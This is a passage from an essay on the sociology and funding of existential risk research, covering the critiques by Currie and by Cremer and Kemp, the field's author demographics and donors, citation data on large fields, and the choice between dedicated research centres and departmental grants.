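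He argues, building on work by the philosopher Kyle Stanford, that modern science encourages cold searches. Scientists depend on their peers for grants, publications and jobs, and peers tend to agree about which questions are worth asking. Funders want to know in advance what a project will achieve, and researchers exploring a new subject often can't tell them. The head of a large laboratory who gambles on a strange idea also risks the careers of everyone who works there.

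Researchers who cross disciplines face a further penalty. The most respected journals usually cover the core topics of one discipline, so work that combines several ends up in less respected journals. Departments also prefer to hire people who work on core topics. Few young scientists can safely ignore this. According to a *Nature* editorial cited by Currie, only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post.

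According to Currie, a scientist who warns about the dangers of a new technology in her own subject may also harm her own prospects, because money and researchers can quickly leave a subject that starts to look illegitimate.

Currie thinks existential risk needs hotter searches than this system allows, for three reasons:

- **The events are unprecedented.** Researchers have no earlier cases from which to build a model.
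- **Many systems interact.** An extreme solar flare could disable satellites and damage the ozone layer, and the effects on trade, health and politics would each depend on the others.
- **Nobody has a complete list of the risks.** A search that stays close to known dangers could miss the worst one.

The argument is informal, as Currie acknowledges. He expects exceptions, some glaring, and calls his list of causes speculative. His definition also doesn't distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one. A community that tried many wild ideas would score well on it even if nearly all of them were worthless, so the field would still need a way to discard the bad ones.

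But Currie doesn't think every researcher has to be a maverick. Cautious researchers can explore a wide range of ideas as a group if their backgrounds differ. A virologist, a historian of famine and an electrical engineer, each doing careful work, will probably cover more ground than three philosophers with the same training. Currie also points to palaeontologists, who study one-off events by combining many kinds of evidence and building models to suit each case. If he is right, established disciplines can contribute a lot to existential risk research, provided no single one dominates it.

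### The criticism that the field rests on one set of values

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they published the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They argue that what they call the "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism** is the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond present human limits.
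- **Total utilitarianism** is the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better.
- **Strong longtermism** is the view that, in some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the far future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a risk. Suppose humanity lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without any major new technology. By Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would see the two as equivalent. The definition puts them in the same category, though it doesn't imply that they are equally bad, and this grouping may affect researchers' priorities.

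Cremer and Kemp think few people share the whole set of beliefs. In one survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. Evidence about the wider public is thin, because nobody had surveyed them on transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view can be correct, but they object to relying on one when so much about morality is uncertain.

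*Democratising Risk* uses citation counts to support its claim that Bostrom's framework dominates the field. By May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper proposing a different way to analyse the risks had 24. The comparison, which *Democratising Risk* calls imperfect, exaggerates the gap because it sets two papers against one, and Bostrom's had been available for much longer. Per paper and per year, the ratio is about five to one instead of 44 to one, which still suggests that newcomers mostly learn Bostrom's framework.

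#### How a larger field could do harm

Cremer and Kemp worry most about "response risk", the danger that the field's advice will make matters worse. Jehn and colleagues describe a possible example, which is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as some researchers have considered. The particles need constant replacement, so if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly while societies were already in trouble. One study in their review considers this risk low, and the experts disagree about whether spraying would do more harm than the warming it is meant to prevent.

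Mistaken advice matters more when people in power listen to it. Cremer and Kemp point out that a report by the UN Secretary-General mentions existential risk, and that a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has passed advice from the field's scholars to the UK government. A field ten times larger would probably have more influence, but it would also have more people able to find its errors, if they were free to look for them.

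How the field recruits will largely determine whether growth spreads the founders' assumptions or dilutes them. Supervisors tend to pass on their own approach, so a field that trains all its own newcomers will probably reproduce the views it started with. People from other disciplines bring different methods and are more likely to question the field's assumptions. Recruiting them causes the most displacement, but it may also give the field more variety.

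### Who does the research and who pays for it

The field covers a broad subject, but its authors are a less varied group. Jehn and colleagues find that authors in the United States and the UK contribute around 60 per cent of publications, and that very few authors live outside the mostly rich countries of the OECD. About 75 per cent of authors are men, according to a program that guessed gender from first names. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. The share of men is about 85 per cent in research on food security and resilience, while research on pandemics and biotechnology is closer to evenly balanced.

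Some of this reflects science in general, which also has more male than female authors. These figures don't show that this makes the research worse, although Jehn and colleagues think more diverse perspectives typically lead to sounder conclusions. The narrow geography is easier to connect with gaps in the work. People in a country that imports most of its grain may ask questions about a global famine that would not occur to a researcher in Oxford or California.

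The choice of topics is uneven too. AI gets far more attention than nuclear war, and Jehn and colleagues call ecosystem collapse "surprisingly under-researched". By contrast, one study in the review found that 69 per cent of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library concerned nuclear war.

These gaps may do less harm than they seem to, because older research communities already study nuclear war and ecosystems. Jehn and colleagues want more research on all the other risks, but not less on AI. They also want closer ties with the people who already study those other risks.

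Past growth has made the field broader. Between 2000 and 2010, most publications were on its foundations or on governance. Since then, authors have spread more evenly across the topics, and research on food security after a catastrophe became a distinct topic in 2015. This is modest evidence against the fear that growth only produces more work on the founders' interests.

The field's money comes from even fewer people than its papers do. Cremer and Kemp listed some of the main donors in the 2021 version of *Democratising Risk*. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute and sat on CSER's advisory board. Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, supported a $25 million AI safety programme at the same institute. Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other projects on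 global catastrophic risk. AI received 59 per cent of that total, although some of the grants had nothing to do with existential risk.

Donors can shape a field without telling anyone what to conclude, because they decide which topics have jobs, and researchers who hope for another grant may keep their criticisms to themselves. Yet Open Philanthropy paid for the review in which Jehn and colleagues point out how much of the field's work is on AI, and Cremer and Kemp were employed at two of the field's main centres. Criticism is therefore possible, though nobody can count the papers that cautious researchers decided not to write. The critics are also a small circle. Kemp is one of Jehn's co-authors, so the review isn't wholly independent support for *Democratising Risk*.

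### Where the two worries conflict

Bostrom fears that established disciplines will take over the field's money, while Cremer and Kemp want the field to adopt more of those disciplines' methods, especially those of climate science and disaster research.

Disaster researchers ask what the hazard is, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and how well they can respond. Floods of the same height may kill thousands in one city and nobody in another with good defences. Cremer and Kemp think existential risk researchers pay too much attention to the hazard and too little to exposure, vulnerability and response.

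Someone who shares Bostrom's worry can reply that these methods work well for floods because there have been many floods to study. Human extinction has never happened, so a grant panel that insists on equally good evidence will favor careful studies of floods and other smaller disasters over the most important projects.

The critics have a good answer for some risks. Researchers can study how people would feed themselves if something blocked the sunlight for several years without knowing how often that happens, or whether the cause would be a volcano, an asteroid or a nuclear war. They can measure food stocks and model trade. This method is harder to apply to AI, because a highly capable system might search for weaknesses people had overlooked.

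The dispute about values is harder to settle. Cremer and Kemp would separate research on whether a catastrophe could kill everyone from arguments about how bad that would be. Two scientists can agree on whether people on isolated islands would survive a pandemic while disagreeing about the moral importance of future generations. But a funder still has to decide which questions to pay for, and even a threshold such as 10 million deaths involves a value judgement.

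Cremer and Kemp would have a much wider range of people make such judgements. But the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, whom Currie cites, thinks the public tends to neglect very rare catastrophes, because people find it hard to imagine events they have never experienced and become numb to enormous numbers of deaths. If he is right, public control could lead to even more money going to familiar risks. Cremer and Kemp reply that surveys aren't enough and that people need a chance to deliberate. Deliberation could help people imagine unfamiliar events, but it might do little to reduce their numbness to large death tolls.

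The disagreement about methods is narrower than it looks. Bostrom warns about disciplines choosing convenient questions, whereas the critics mainly want to borrow those disciplines' methods. So a funder can choose the question and let applicants from any discipline propose a method. The question has to be specific, because a volcanologist could relabel her project to fit a call for "research on volcanic hazards". That would be harder with a call for research on how the world would cope with a "global catastrophic food failure", since the researchers who coined this term require a worldwide shortfall of at least 5 per cent over several years.

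But precise questions also give more power to the people who write them. If two or three donors set all the questions, the field will be safe from the influence of the established disciplines but more dependent on its donors' opinions. Several funders with different priorities, each asking precise questions, would reduce both dangers.

### Do large fields ignore new ideas?

Growth might also make good ideas harder to notice. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They suggest that readers who can't keep up with new papers fall back on the famous ones, and that new ideas compete for attention, so none gets enough to become widely known.

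In electrical engineering, the most cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it produced 100,000. Chu and Evans also looked at whether new papers disrupt earlier work or develop it. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the older papers it drew on.

| Papers a year in the subject | New papers that are more disruptive than developing | New papers among the most disruptive 5 per cent |
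|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Existential risk research is well below the smallest size in the table. If it grew tenfold, it would publish about 1,500 papers a year, and interpolating between the estimates suggests that about 45 per cent of new papers would be disruptive. If it grew a hundredfold, about 24 per cent would be. So the problem is a poor argument against a tenfold expansion but a reasonable one against a hundredfold expansion.

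Even that conclusion is uncertain. Older subjects tend to be larger, and Chu and Evans can't rule out that a subject's age explains part of the pattern. A new subject may try many approaches, settle on one that works and grow because of it. Chu and Evans do find that size matters even when they allow for the passage of time. Citations are also an imperfect measure of new ideas, and a disruptive paper may be wrong.

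Existential risk research also overlaps with larger fields. A paper on AI safety competes for readers with thousands of other machine-learning papers each year. AI safety researchers may therefore already face the problems of a large field, while philosophers who write about human extinction do not. A small field can also have a fixed set of famous papers, as the citations to Bostrom suggest.

### Dedicated centres or grants within departments

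A funder can pay for a centre devoted to existential risk or give grants to researchers in ordinary departments. Centres make it easier to work across disciplines. In *Meet the researcher Adrian Currie*, an interview published by CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre, Currie says such work is "often extremely difficult" but that CSER had plenty of room for it. People hired to study existential risk also have less reason than grant applicants in other departments to relabel an old project as existential risk research.

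But a centre's staff may come to share assumptions, and they often depend on the same donors. The centre also needs a host willing to process its appointments, as FHI's closure showed.

Departments already have permanent posts, students and colleagues who can spot a technical error. Climate science and epidemiology departments exist all over the world, so grants to them could reach many more countries than grants to a few centres in Britain and the United States. The weakness, as Currie describes, is that a lecturer who needs promotion will avoid straying too far from her discipline's core topics, even if her grant application promised otherwise.

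The strain on universities also differs. Suppose a donor wants the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers. A centre might hire 20 people, who would leave their departments or never join one. Grants could instead pay 100 academics to spend one day a week on the subject. This would provide the same amount of research time, but nobody would leave and no department would lose much, especially if the grant also paid for replacement teaching. However, one day a week is very little time to learn a new subject, so these academics would be more tempted to stay close to what they know.

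Currie's career suggests a compromise. He left CSER for a lectureship at Exeter, so a department gained someone with experience of existential risk research. A centre that employs people for a few years and then sends them back to ordinary departments takes less from other subjects over time and spreads knowledge of the field. But it loses the experienced people it needs as supervisors, unless they continue to supervise from their new posts.

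Established groups that model crops or track diseases can study the worst cases with their existing methods if the grant specifies those cases. A centre is better suited to questions that no department regards as its own, such as how a pandemic and a war might make each other worse. Jehn and colleagues recommend funding regional hubs and researchers outside the countries where the field is concentrated. If these hubs were attached to existing departments, they could borrow supervisors from neighbouring subjects while training their own.
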